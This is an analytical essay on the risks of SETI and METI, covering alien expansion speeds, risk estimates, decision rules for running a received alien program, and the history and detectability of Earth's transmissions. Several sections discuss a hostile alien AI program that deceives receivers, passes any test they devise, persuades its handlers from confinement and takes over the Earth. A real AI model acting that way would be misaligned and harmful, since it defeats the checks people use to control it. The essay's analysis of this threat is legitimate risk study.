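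The third number, the speed, is inferred from our seeing no expanding civilisations in the sky. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose such civilisations begin at random and have filled half of space. Let *m* be the average number whose ships could have reached a given place by now. The chance that none has is e⁻ᵐ, which must equal one half, so *m* is about 0.69. If ships travel at speed *v* and light at speed *c*, the average number whose light has arrived but whose ships have not is *m* multiplied by (*c*/*v*)³ − 1, the ratio of the volume only light has covered to the volume ships have covered.

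If civilisations expand at half the speed of light, we should expect to see nearly five of them, and the chance of seeing none is below 1 per cent. That chance rises to 52 per cent at 0.8*c*, 77 per cent at 0.9*c* and 98 per cent at 0.99*c*. Simulations by Hanson and colleagues show a similar pattern, in which a new civilisation will probably see no others if expansion is faster than roughly three quarters of light speed. Since astronomers see no such civilisations, Hanson and colleagues infer that expansion is faster than half the speed of light.

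This counts against the theory of SETI attacks in two ways. Fast expansion makes every shell thin, and if settled space looks different, the empty sky is direct evidence that the Earth isn't in anyone's shell.

The model also implies that a sender would have few civilisations to deceive. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if more than about one quiet civilisation in a thousand turned grabby, we shouldn't expect any other quiet civilisation to be active where we could see it. For one to be active in our own galaxy now, fewer than one in ten million would have to turn grabby. Both figures assume that quiet civilisations last a million years each. Turchin's version, with many civilisations in one galaxy and no interstellar travel, avoids the shell problem only if almost no civilisation ever expands.

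### How secure is the model?

The argument rests on a single known history of life, and the timing puzzle depends heavily on small, long-lived stars. Their planets may be poorly suited to life because of violent flares, or because one side always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues answer that these problems would have to rule out almost all small stars to resolve the puzzle, and that life elsewhere, for instance on worlds covered by ocean, need not develop as it did on Earth.

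Kipping reports that Mills and colleagues "forcefully challenged" the idea of hard steps in 2025. Without hard steps, a long-lived planet loses its enormous advantage, humans may not be early, and we have less need of grabby civilisations to explain when we appeared.

Kipping's own model includes only the rate at which galaxies produce something that spreads, the speed of spread, and the earliest time it could start. It doesn't assume hard steps or require settled space to look unusual. If spreading could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and proceeds at 0.1*c*, half the universe is full by now if only one galaxy in a million has ever started it. Near light speed, one in a billion is enough. Expansion could therefore fill the universe even if it almost never began, so its absence here is informative. But in the model, the wave takes over every galaxy it reaches, which fits self-copying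 machines much better than messages.

At 0.1*c*, the shell that signals have reached but ships have not has 999 times the volume of the occupied sphere. If expanders at that speed had filled just a thousandth of space, a typical empty place would be within signal range of one expander on average. At 0.99*c*, the average would be only 0.02, even with half of space full. Whether a message could reach us before the ships therefore depends more on the ships' speed than on how full the universe is.

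Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, show that the empty sky may be weaker evidence about expansion speed than Hanson and colleagues suppose. They use the self-indication assumption, the disputed principle that people should favour theories implying more observers in their own situation. Slow expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours, so they divide the weight given to each speed *v* by *v*³. Someone who initially thought 0.1*c* and 0.9*c* equally likely would then favour the slower speed by 729 to 1.

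A search of the sky that finds nothing raises the estimate of speed again. In Olson and Ord's equations, a survey that could detect half of all visible civilisations and found none would cut the odds in favour of lower speeds from 729 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. A perfect survey would restore the even odds that the person started with, and no search could push them further towards high speeds. By this reasoning, the best guide to speed is what engineers might be able to build.

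### How fast could the ships travel?

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) make the main engineering case for a thin shell in *Eternity in six hours*. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does and to automate any task they can perform. A probe would then need to carry only a small self-copying machine, which could build everything else from an asteroid at its destination. They settle on 30 grams for the machine, including an AI and robotic arms, and point out that an acorn of about a gram contains enough to build a tree that makes more acorns.

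A fixed installation at home would launch the probes, so each would have to carry only the fuel it needs to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to begin colonising the entire reachable universe. Three kinds of braking rocket give three speeds:

| Braking rocket | Speed | Launch mass for a 30-gram machine | Resulting shell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
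| Nuclear fission | 0.5*c* | 35 tonnes | 87.5% |
| Nuclear fusion | 0.8*c* | 15 tonnes | 48.8% |
| Antimatter | 0.99*c* | 5 kilograms | 3.0% |

A better launcher can't remove the limit for the weaker fuels, because the mass needed for braking grows very steeply with speed. Stopping the same 30 grams from 0.99*c* with fusion would take more than a billion tonnes of fuel. A heavier machine also needs more fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg give 500 tonnes as an upper limit for the machine, based on an older design by Robert Freitas. A fusion probe of that size travelling at 0.8*c* would weigh over 200 million tonnes at launch.

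Only antimatter makes the shell very thin, and Armstrong and Sandberg rank it as the most speculative of the three. But they ignore ways of braking without fuel, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against a galaxy's magnetic field, which might greatly reduce the fuel needed for high speeds. Stops along the way would make little difference. Olson estimates that they would take a thousand to ten thousand years, against millions of years in flight. On a journey of 2.5 million light years at 0.99*c*, a stop of ten thousand years lowers the average speed to 0.986*c* and thickens the shell from 3.0 to 4.1 per cent.

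The shell almost vanishes when the senders travel at very nearly the speed of light. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a vessel so fast that its signals would arrive only 0.15 seconds before it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted in 2018 that anyone could be more than 90 per cent confident of expansion above 0.9*c*, because physics and cosmology are not well enough understood. This seems right, and even a modest chance of slower expansion has a large effect. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that expansion proceeds at 0.99*c* and a 10 per cent chance that it proceeds at 0.5*c*. The average share of the signal sphere in the shell is 11 per cent, almost four times the share at 0.99*c*, and more than three quarters of it comes from the less likely case. Armstrong and Sandberg's argument lowers the estimated danger, but we can't dismiss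 the danger unless we can rule out the slower speeds.

### Why has nobody seen them?

Slow expansion gives a message time to arrive before its senders, but it should also make them easier to see. Olson calculated how large the nearest settled region would look from the Earth. In the scenarios where we should expect any visible regions, its typical size is between 0.1 and 10 per cent of the whole sky. One per cent is about 2,000 times the area of the full Moon. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) likewise predicts that any observable ones would form clusters of altered galaxies, whose edges advance at a moderate fraction of light speed.

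A sender who wanted attention could also build a beacon far more noticeable than odd-looking galaxies. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about these risks, compares such a beacon with a quasar, the brilliant core of a distant galaxy. Quasars are only about 100 times as luminous as a galaxy, yet ordinary surveys find them across the universe. A civilisation able to turn matter directly into energy could match a quasar by using up roughly the mass of the Sun every few years, and a galaxy contains billions of stars. Surveys should already have detected a beacon that bright.

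Dai allows that dust might hide a beacon or that the surveys might have missed that part of the sky. Astronomers might also have catalogued it as a natural quasar, though a beacon would work poorly if it looked natural. The most likely explanations are that we aren't within signal range of any expansionist civilisation, or that any within range isn't trying hard to be noticed.

The evidence about settled galaxies is weaker. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes that the infrared survey G-HAT found no obvious civilisations spanning whole galaxies. It looked for waste heat, which a civilisation should give off if it uses much of its stars' light. But Olson observed in 2015 that such searches had examined nearby galaxies one at a time. The regions he predicts would be about a billion light years away, a distance also given in *The Search for Technosignatures*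 (2026), a review of the field. They would appear as large groups of similarly altered galaxies with a sharp boundary, which those searches could easily miss.

Settled galaxies might also look almost normal. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* proposes that machines could spread quietly, in which case the lack of conspicuous civilisations is evidence only against loud ones. Olson points out that a settled galaxy's appearance depends on the technology used. Structures that enclose stars would dim their visible light and add infrared, while engines powered by tiny artificial black holes might leave the starlight unchanged. Hanson and colleagues concede that the changes could be too subtle for anyone to have noticed. In that case, the empty sky no longer implies that civilisations expand quickly, and they suggest that astronomers look for faint circular borders between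 settled and unsettled space.

So the worry about messages holds only if expansion is fairly slow and settled space is hard to recognise. Neither assumption is absurd, but the theory also requires a civilisation that hides its presence while sending messages to strangers.

### A message meant for people with computers

One explanation for this odd combination is that the sender doesn't want to be found too soon. Karl Jansky detected radio waves from space in the early 1930s, when nobody had a computer that could run an alien program. If he had picked up a message containing a harmful program, people would have had decades to study it, and perhaps agree to ban it, before anyone could run it. A clever sender might therefore design a signal that only a civilisation with computers could find.

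Simply making the signal faint would work badly, because a receiver ten times closer gets a signal 100 times as strong. A broadcast faint enough to escape early telescopes in one galaxy would be obvious in another. It would be better to spread the signal so thinly over time and frequency that it looked like noise until someone did a great deal of calculation. Then the search would require computers, wherever the receivers lived. Volunteers' computers in SETI@home did roughly this kind of calculation.

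This gives the reply a mechanism and a motive that doesn't depend on the silence it is meant to explain. The strategy still has a serious drawback for the sender, because a signal that is hard to find may go undiscovered until the receivers have advanced AI of their own. A sender has to weigh losing victims who find the message before they can run it against losing those who find it too late or never. If the sender could persuade receivers to keep a program until their computers improved, an obvious signal might capture more of them.

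Hiding the message would also not hide the galaxies its senders had settled. A region covering 1 per cent of the sky would give off the same waste heat whether or not the sender wanted people with computers to find the message. The reply can explain why nobody has found a beacon, but not why no settlements are visible.

The idea that senders aim at civilisations with computers but no advanced AI is more than a way to rescue the theory, because it makes a risky prediction. It can explain the silence before about 1960, when people had radio telescopes but little computing power, and it explains less of the silence with every decade since. If it is right, people today are the audience senders want, and a well-designed signal should turn up soon. Continued silence through the next few decades of much more powerful searches would count heavily against it, unless its defenders again revised which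 civilisations they think senders aim at.

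## How large is the risk, and could running an alien program ever be right?

Very few people have estimated the overall danger of listening, and their figures differ by a factor of about a trillion. Turchin gave the highest in an earlier version of his article, where he put the chance of extinction from a SETI attack at about 1 per cent "based on some reasonable assumptions". In the version published in 2018, he says only that the risk "may be regarded as minor".

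Turchin and Denkenberger list a SETI attack among the biggest risks connected with aliens. The other two are the absence of aliens, which they take as a sign that something ahead of us destroys most civilisations, and the possibility that aliens are running our world as a simulation. We can't infer from this list how probable an attack is.

### Two estimates with their working

In 2022 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 0.1 to 0.2 per cent chance that SETI directly causes human extinction within 1,000 years. He thought it about 99 per cent likely that at least one argument for the safety of listening succeeds. The main arguments were that expanding civilisations travel almost as fast as their signals and that we would already see them. He put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent if all the arguments fail, and multiplied this by the remaining 1 per cent chance that they do.

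Barnett warned that this estimate was far from robust. If he were 99.9 per cent confident in the arguments for safety, the risk would fall to 0.01 to 0.02 per cent, and at 95 per cent it would rise to between 0.5 and 1 per cent. It is hard to say which level of confidence is right. He also doesn't derive the 10 to 20 per cent figure from anything.

His figure averages one or two chances in a million per year over 1,000 years. If senders aim at civilisations that have computers but no advanced AI, though, most of the risk falls in the next few decades.

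One reader thought Barnett's estimate far too high. Even granting that there are expansionist aliens nearby, the reader put the danger at trillionths of a per cent, and supported this with rough guesses for six conditions. For a message broadcast to everyone, three of the guesses were "no chance", so the product is zero. For a message aimed at humanity, the guesses multiply to one in 100 million:

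| Condition | Reader's guess | If people run the program on purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sender knows enough about human languages to write code that runs here | 1% | The message teaches its own simple language |
| The code suits the arbitrary design of human computers | 10% | Receivers simulate the sender's machine |
| Every bit arrives correctly | 1% | Receivers compare repeated copies and fill the gaps |
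| Receivers have enough computing power | 1% | This still matters |
| The message holds enough data for the program to become capable | 100% | This still matters |
| Receivers fail to notice the danger and stop in time | 10% | This still matters, though one willing group may be enough |

The top half of the table mostly concerns accidental execution, not a Trojan horse. Without those three conditions, the product is one in 1,000. This figure assumes that a hostile sender has aimed a program at us and that we have learned to read it, so it doesn't estimate the overall risk. But it does show that the full product is so small mostly because of conditions for a kind of attack that few people now defend as plausible.

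The reader said that each guess assumed the earlier conditions held, as it should when the guesses are multiplied. But the guesses still seem to treat the conditions as too independent. A sender who knew human programming languages would probably also know how much computing power humans have.

Treating the tests as independent can greatly understate the chance that a sender passes them all. Suppose 1 per cent of senders are so capable that they pass each of six tests 90 per cent of the time, and the rest always fail. The chance that a random sender passes all six is about 0.5 per cent. Assuming independence, we would multiply six chances of 0.9 per cent and get about one in two trillion.

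Best guesses can also mislead when the steps really are independent. Anders Sandberg points out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that multiplying single estimates can give a very different result from using the full range of uncertainty, and that the same problem arises in other chains of risk, such as a pathogen escaping from a laboratory. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent. Multiplying the middle values gives one in a trillion. But the average for each step is 3.7 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives a result about 2,600 times as large.

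No one can check these estimates against experience. Another of Barnett's readers offered to bet 3 per cent of their wealth that aliens would not contact us in the next 1,000 years, but neither side would live long enough to collect the winnings.

### Judgements without numbers

Other writers give only a verdict. Hippke and Learned, for example, call the risk very small. Schneier, commenting on their paper, thought people were more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs, and one of his readers added that such AIs would be made on Earth and easier to bring about. This comparison is reasonable, since an attack from space needs a sender and a successful message as well as a dangerous program, but it doesn't show how large the risk from space is.

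According to Turchin, the astronomer Alan Penny accepted that listening may be dangerous but saw no reason to stop, because nobody can determine how likely the danger is. Taken literally, this would also undermine the case for listening, since nobody can determine the chance of a useful message either. A better version of the argument is that the unknown harms and benefits may roughly cancel. As an example of a benefit, Turchin suggests that a message might warn humans not to perform an experiment that had destroyed other planets, but he adds that the warning might be a trick to keep humans from a useful technology.

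### Acting on a tiny probability

Suppose a government values each life at $10 million, which is close to what American regulators use, and counts only the roughly 8 billion people now alive. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, a precaution that removes it entirely is worth up to $80 trillion. If the risk is one in 100 million, the precaution is worth $800 million, and if it is a trillionth of a per cent, $800. The estimates above therefore differ too widely to settle how much a government should spend.

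Counting future people makes the problem worse. If extinction would also prevent a quadrillion future lives, each of these sums grows by a factor of about 125,000, and even the lowest estimate justifies spending $100 million.

Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. You don't believe him, but if you decide only by multiplying the reward by its probability, he can overcome your doubts by promising more. Someone who warns of human extinction might similarly sway people who reason this way.

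One could accept the calculation, since people buy insurance against unlikely disasters and even a small chance of losing everyone justifies some expense. But insurers have records of past fires and floods, while an estimate of SETI risk can change a thousandfold when someone rethinks one step.

Another is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. Whether a risk falls below the threshold then depends on how people divide it up. The middle of Barnett's range is 0.15 per cent over 1,000 years. Spread evenly, that is 1.5 in a million per year, which is above the threshold, but about one in 8 million per month, so a government that reviewed the danger every month would never act on it.

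Sceptics can also distrust the estimate itself. When an argument has little evidence behind it, people could probably make many similar arguments for other dangers, and nobody can guard against them all. One commenter on Barnett's work thought it unfair to single out SETI, because ordinary telescopes and gravitational-wave detectors might pick up a harmful message too. In *X-risks of SETI and METI?*, a discussion among people who work on existential risk, one participant feared that journalists would treat aliens as a danger equal to AI and germs, which researchers have studied far more.

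Another participant in that discussion gave a tentative argument for delay that doesn't require a precise probability. Once people know that aliens exist, they can't unlearn it, so it may be wise to hold off searching until they understand the risks and benefits better. This is an advantage of waiting. But finding aliens is the purpose of SETI, and the argument could justify waiting indefinitely unless someone says what further understanding would be enough.

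The argument about tiny probabilities matters much less if Barnett is roughly right, because people already spend money to avoid risks of 0.1 per cent and don't consider this a case of Pascal's mugging. If the sceptical reader is right, a few cheap precautions may still be worthwhile, but the case for anything costly depends on an unsettled question in decision theory.

### When refusing is also dangerous

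These calculations compare a dangerous message with no message. The choice changes if people already have a program and expect to die out unless they run it. Turchin imagines senders who know that most young civilisations destroy themselves and who want to help. He supposes that humanity has a 1 per cent chance of surviving by itself, while the program has a 50 per cent chance of saving everyone and a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. Running it would multiply the chance of survival by 50.

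Let *s* be the chance of surviving without the program and *b* the chance that the program is benign. Suppose a benign program always saves its receivers, a harmful one always destroys them, and survival is equally good with or without the program. Then people should run the program only if *b* is greater than *s*.

If survival under an alien program is worth only half as much as survival without one, *b* must be more than twice *s* to justify running it. Turchin's case easily meets this stricter condition. If *s* is 60 per cent, no program could meet it, because *b* can't exceed 100 per cent.

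The rule explains a disagreement between Barnett and one of his readers. Barnett and a co-writer argued that even if 90 per cent of alien civilisations were friendly, the other 10 per cent would be frightening enough to justify not listening for now. The reader replied that humanity is already in danger from AI, so a message with a 10 per cent chance of being unfriendly might be worth reading. With *b* at 90 per cent, the rule favours reading the message only if humanity's own chance of survival is below 90 per cent. Barnett expects people to do fairly well at making AI safe, so he sees little need for alien help.

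### If safe AI is hard for everyone

Turchin chooses *b* and *s* separately, but they are probably connected. People who think humanity will fail to build a safe AI usually think so because the problem is hard, and it was presumably hard for the senders too.

Suppose 1 per cent of civilisations build an AI that shares their aims, and the other 99 per cent build one that doesn't and lose control of it. If both kinds of AI send programs equally often, a received program has a 1 per cent chance of coming from a civilisation that succeeded. If humanity is typical, its chance of building an AI that shares its aims is also 1 per cent, so running the program would not improve its odds. To reach Turchin's 50 per cent, each AI that shares its makers' aims would have to send 99 times as many programs as each one that doesn't.

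The result is more favourable if most civilisations die of something other than AI, because civilisations that die without building AI send no programs. If nine in ten of the failures came from war, disease or similar causes, *b* would rise to about 9 per cent while *s* stayed at 1 per cent. Running an alien program therefore makes more sense as a defence against a coming plague than against a home-made AI.

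Under Turchin's own theory, 50 per cent looks far too high, because he expects natural selection to make destructive, self-copying messages the most common kind. If they outnumbered friendly messages by 1,000 to one, *b* would be about 0.1 per cent, and even a civilisation with a 1 per cent chance of survival should refuse to run the program. His example is consistent with this theory only if people have good evidence that the message they received is an exception.

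One of Barnett's readers suggested a way to raise *b*. If humanity committed to sending only friendly messages, it might infer that other civilisations had made the same commitment when they were in the same position. This could be true of some civilisations that reason like humans, but the inference does not apply to a damaged or runaway program, which never made any commitment.

Finding a message might also change *s*. Turchin argues that a SETI attack works best when new civilisations appear often but rarely grow into senders, most plausibly because they die out. Discovering an attack would then be evidence that humanity's own prospects are poor, and so a reason to take the risk. But a hostile sender would welcome this reasoning, because readers convinced they were doomed would need very little other inducement to take the risk.

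### Waiting, testing and partial use

The rule offers only two choices, to run the program now or never. People could also study it first. The table assumes that *b* is 50 per cent and that they have a free and perfect test:

| Chance of surviving without the program | Run it now | Never run it | Test it, then decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
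| 80% | 50% | 80% | 90% |

Testing helps most when people have about an even chance of surviving without the program. In Turchin's example, testing adds only half a percentage point to the chance of survival, because people who rejected the program after testing it would almost certainly die anyway. If his 99 per cent danger were spread evenly over a century, a year of testing would lower the chance of survival from 50 to about 48 per cent, because people might die during that year.

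A real test would be much less reliable. In *Weird question*, a discussion he began in 2018, Paul Christiano supposes that a mature civilisation could have run a billion billion simulations of civilisations like ours. A hostile program prepared using such simulations would probably pass any test its receivers thought of. Another participant objected that a sender can't learn much about a particular civilisation from knowing what civilisations are like in general. The objection has some force, but a sender who has to deceive only one group in many doesn't need to know each of them well.

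Waiting may also raise *s*, because humanity's chance of survival depends partly on what people do. If the main danger is an AI they are building, they can slow down or stop. Treating *s* as fixed at 1 per cent rules out this possibility. But while one group waits, another with a copy of the program may run it.

People could also use only part of a message. They might read a warning, or ask a confined program for mathematical proofs, which they could check without trusting the program. A proof that answers the question asked can still reveal something dangerous, and the program may persuade people if it can talk to them. But limited use might bring some benefit without giving the program control, so *b* exceeding *s* doesn't by itself justify releasing it.

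When many groups have copies of the program, the decision to run it tends to fall to whoever is most pessimistic about humanity or most trusting of the sender. Suppose every group thinks the program has a 50 per cent chance of being benign, but one group puts humanity's chance without it at 5 per cent and the others put it at 95. Only the pessimistic group will run it, and its choice decides the outcome for everyone.

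### Would it matter whose AI it was?

An AI may faithfully pursue what its makers wanted and still have no interest in humans. Christiano nonetheless argued in 2018 that people might have reason to run one sent by aliens. If humans are likely to build a misaligned AI, he reasoned, the alien message could be a last, desperate chance at a good outcome. The outcome would be bad if the aliens had also failed to align their AI, but if they had succeeded, he thought humans should be happy for it to take over the Earth.

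He appeals to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people should judge an arrangement as if they didn't know which place in it they would occupy. Imagine two civilisations, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of building an AI that shares its aims. If each accepts only its own AI, on average one of the two planets ends up with an AI that some civilisation wanted. If a civilisation that fails can accept the other's successful AI, the average rises to one and a half planets. Someone who didn't know which civilisation they would belong to, and who valued both equally, would choose to share.

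The example assumes that a civilisation can tell it is about to fail and can recognise a successful AI. It also counts a planet run for aliens as a good outcome, even if its original inhabitants get nothing. Christiano claimed only that the argument applies when humanity's prospects for making AI safe are worse than average, which avoids the tie that arises for a typical civilisation.

He acknowledged that his analysis took a cooperative attitude towards aliens, and that whether this was correct was a complicated question. Apart from the moral argument, he thought acausal trade might support this attitude. In acausal trade, parties who can't communicate or affect one another still help each other, because each expects the other to reason the same way. For example, an alien AI might spare humans or give them some share of the future because it expects humans in its position to do the same.

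Wei Dai, replying in *Weird question*, found the moral argument "not very compelling". He also had doubts about acausal trade, which would require the aliens to use something like updateless decision theory. Under that approach, which Dai had proposed, an agent follows the policy that would have seemed best before it learned its own situation. The aliens would also have to believe that their choices were closely enough linked to ours. Dai doubted that superintelligent aliens would see such a link with "barely intelligent primates", and pointed out that humans would be in trouble if either assumption failed.

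Dai's objection is strong because humans would hand over control first and could not take it back if the AI did not reciprocate. The moral argument does not require reciprocity, but it can persuade only those who care about alien and human futures almost equally. Someone who mainly wants people alive today to survive would need to know what the aliens' AI would do with those people, which can't be learned from reasoning behind a veil of ignorance.

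James Miller and Turchin returned to Christiano's argument in November 2025, in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*. They think people should normally avoid alien signals entirely, but that listening becomes worthwhile if humanity expects to create an unfriendly superintelligence. In that case, they say, a misaligned alien AI could not make things worse. That is true only if doom is otherwise certain, because a hostile program would remove any remaining chance that people could stop their own project.

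Christiano came to think that the choice was unlikely to arise. He had offered a prize for showing whether astronomers would already have noticed a distant civilisation trying to attract attention. After reading Dai's calculations about artificial quasars and revisiting Armstrong and Sandberg's work on fast probes, he concluded that there were probably no unobserved aliens worth looking for, and he planned to give Dai and Armstrong $100 each.

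## Is it dangerous to transmit from Earth?

People who decide never to run an alien program could still endanger themselves by transmitting, because strangers may learn from a transmission that humans exist and where to find them. People have been sending messages into space for more than sixty years.

### What people have sent

In 1962 Soviet scientists sent a short greeting in Morse code towards Venus. The Arecibo message followed in 1974, aimed at the star cluster M13, roughly 25,000 light years away. It includes simple pictures of a human, the structure of DNA, the Solar System and the telescope that sent it. Brin, a scientist and novelist who opposes METI, considers both messages harmless because nobody lives on Venus and M13 is so far away. Gertz (2016) reports in *Reviewing METI* that Frank Drake never expected anyone to receive the Arecibo message and told Gertz that he regretted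 sending it.

Later senders chose nearer stars and more varied content. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues, 2013) reports that the "Teen Age Message" from Evpatoria included material from a group of Russian teenagers, and that the company Lone Signal collected messages from users worldwide. Motherboard's *the argument against calling aliens* mentions that one transmission contained all of Craigslist, a classified advertisements website.

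In 2017 Douglas Vakoch of METI International sent music and a scientific tutorial towards GJ 273b, a possibly habitable planet about 12.4 light years away. According to Centauri Dreams' *Whispering At The Stars* (2017), a 2-megawatt transmitter with a 32-metre dish sent 125 bits a second for 33 minutes, three times over three days. Each transmission therefore contained about 31 kilobytes. The signal should arrive around 2030, and a reply could reach Earth in the early 2040s.

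New Space Economy describes Beacon in the Galaxy as a proposed successor to the Arecibo message, and in 2025 Miller and Turchin suggested warning other civilisations about the AI that humans might create.

### Revealing where we are and what we know

A transmission could do harm by revealing Earth's position or by giving its receivers something to use against us. Every transmission reveals the position, because receivers can learn it from the signal's direction even if they understand none of the content. Similarly, Gertz points out that anyone who found one of the Pioneer or Voyager spacecraft would know at once that it was artificial and could trace its path back to us, so the plaque or record on board would hardly add to the harm. These spacecraft are very slow, though, and aren't heading anywhere in particular.

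Senders can choose what a message contains, and some supporters of METI have suggested uploading the internet. Gertz, a businessman who heads a foundation for SETI research, objects that information may be the only thing worth trading between stars. He would offer a few samples, such as some Beethoven and Maxwell's equations, and withhold Einstein's until the aliens sent something in return.

A more serious objection to sending the internet is that much of our protection against a harmful message comes from the sender's ignorance of human computers and human biology. The internet describes both, and it would also teach aliens our languages and what people find tempting. Aliens who could reply only by radio would then be much better equipped to deceive us. The content would matter less for aliens who could travel here, because they could study us for themselves.

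Whoever transmits also decides what to say on everyone's behalf. Wright and colleagues note that if METI succeeds, its senders alone control the first message, whereas detecting a signal through SETI leaves time to discuss a reply.

### The arguments for silence

Broadview quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as comparing a visit from aliens to Columbus's landing in America, which "didn't turn out well for the Native Americans". Brin and Gertz both oppose METI, but they doubt this kind of scenario. Brin calls Hawking's idea that aliens would travel faster than light to plunder Earth far-fetched, and Gertz points out that aliens could surely find water and minerals at home.

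They worry more about attacks that don't require aliens to come here. Gertz suggests that a projectile the size of a bullet could carry a self-copying pathogen, though its makers would have to know a lot about life on Earth. Both also mention an object hitting Earth at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. At a tenth of light speed, each tonne would release about as much energy as 100 megatons of TNT, twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. To match the energy of the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, usually estimated at around 100 million megatons, the object would need a mass of about a million tonnes. Such an attack is physically possible, but one capable of killing everyone would be an enormous project.

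In Centauri Dreams (2013), Brin accepted that any single bad outcome might be improbable, but argued that nobody knows the odds even to within many orders of magnitude. Gertz compares METI to Russian roulette with an unknown number of bullets. Both want wide consultation before anyone transmits.

The main reason to favour silence is that people can end it whenever they like, but they can't recall a signal. Uncertainty about the odds of harm isn't enough by itself, because the benefits of transmitting are just as uncertain. Waiting would also let people learn more. Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017) notes that large telescopes could examine the atmospheres of nearby planets, and that tiny probes travelling at a fifth of light speed could reach GJ 273b in 62 years. Their report would take another 12 years to arrive, but the total wait would be short on a planet's timescale.

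### The arguments for calling

The Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev, who sent several of the messages from Evpatoria, wanted to end what he called the Great Silence. In *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, he wrote that the purpose was to tell our neighbours "You are not alone!" According to *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020), he also feared that a civilisation that never reached out could die of apathy and isolation. He gave historical examples, but those societies cut themselves off from neighbours they could visit and trade with, and humans have no such neighbours in space.

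Vakoch makes a more scientific argument. He says METI tests the hypothesis that an intentional signal will bring a reply. According to The Space Review, he suggests that other civilisations may stay silent out of respect until a species announces that it wants to talk. If so, listening will never succeed unless somebody transmits first. Gertz, who is hostile to METI, calls a similar idea "a perfectly plausible possibility".

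He replies that any civilisation we could contact is probably far older than ours, and asks why the youngest should speak first. He also suggests that the others may be silent because they know of a danger. It's equally possible that each is waiting for another to begin, in which case their silence is not evidence of danger.

Gertz's other reply is that the experiments are badly designed. An experimenter who sends a message to a star 29 light years away has to start listening for an answer 58 years later and continue for some years, with receivers spaced around the globe so that the star is always above the horizon for at least one of them. Gertz found no plans to do this. In 2016 he expected the Arecibo telescope to close long before any answer could arrive, and it collapsed in 2020. This is a good objection, but it is as much a reason to improve METI as to stop it.

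### Can anyone detect us already?

Supporters of METI often say that a message adds no danger because Earth is already visible. It is certainly visible as a living planet. Oxygen began to build up in its atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago, and a distant astronomer with a good enough telescope could tell that something keeps replacing it. Brin thinks this nearly rules out machines that destroy all life wherever they find it, since they have had more than a billion years to reach Earth. But oxygen doesn't reveal technology, so Earth's survival so far isn't evidence against a civilisation that attacks only potential rivals.

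Radio does reveal technology. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculated how far away a watcher could detect different transmitters. The distance is proportional to √(*PG*/*Bν*), where *P* is the transmitter's power, *B* its bandwidth (the range of frequencies over which it spreads that power) and *ν* its frequency. The gain *G* measures how tightly the antenna focuses its beam. A gain of 100 million means that the beam covers about a hundred-millionth of the sky. The table assumes that the watcher has a square kilometre of antenna:

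| Transmitter | Bandwidth | Share of the sky in the beam | Greatest distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All mobile phones and television | About 1 gigahertz | A tenth | 0.03 light years |
| Lone Signal's messages | 60 kilohertz | A millionth | 1.5 light years |
| One television station's carrier wave | 1 hertz | A tenth | 50 light years |
| American early-warning radar | 0.1 hertz | 1 in 30,000 | 3,000 light years |
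| Steady tone from Evpatoria | 0.1 hertz | 1 in 30 million | 20,000 light years |
| Steady tone from the Arecibo radar | 0.1 hertz | 1 in 100 million | 200,000 light years |

(Haqq-Misra and colleagues print 60,000 light years for the early-warning radar, but their own formula and inputs give about 3,000.)

Bandwidth explains most of the differences. A steady tone puts all its power into one narrow channel but carries almost no information. Sending data faster requires more bandwidth, which shortens the range. At the Arecibo message's 10 bits a second, the same transmitter would need about 100 times the bandwidth of the radar's tone and would reach about a tenth as far. Lone Signal's messages spread their power over such a wide range of frequencies that they would fade below this watcher's threshold before reaching the nearest star, 4.2 light years away.

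The distances also seem to depend on a nearly perfect receiver. With a receiver about as quiet as the best on Earth (a noise temperature of 20 kelvin), a television carrier would drop to the noise level after about three light years, and the watcher would have to average the signal for a long time to detect it much farther away. The Arecibo tone would still reach about 50,000 light years. This largely explains why the two camps disagree about television. Gertz says Arecibo itself could not have picked up Earth's television from the nearest stars, and he is probably right, but a much better and larger telescope might.

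Some supporters of METI reply that aliens could use their own star as a lens. The star's gravity bends radio waves to a focus, where a receiver could pick up very faint signals. Gertz answers that the receiver would have to be 550 times as far from its star as the Earth is from the Sun, where one orbit takes about 13,000 years. It would point at us only briefly in each orbit, so watching us reliably would take millions of receivers. His argument holds for aliens who search the sky at random, but aliens who had already noticed the oxygen in our atmosphere would know where to put a receiver.

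Radar is the better reason to think that we are already detectable, since its beams reach across much of the galaxy, but those beams are very narrow. By Gertz's count, Earth's radio waves since 1930 had passed about 7,000 stars by 2016. The Arecibo radar, pointed in a random direction, had about a one in 14,000 chance of hitting one of them, whereas a METI sender aims at a star and hits it every time. Gertz adds that astronomers could switch off a planetary radar when a nearby star lies behind its target. Military radars are more likely than planetary radars to hit a star, because their beams are wider and they operate more of the time.

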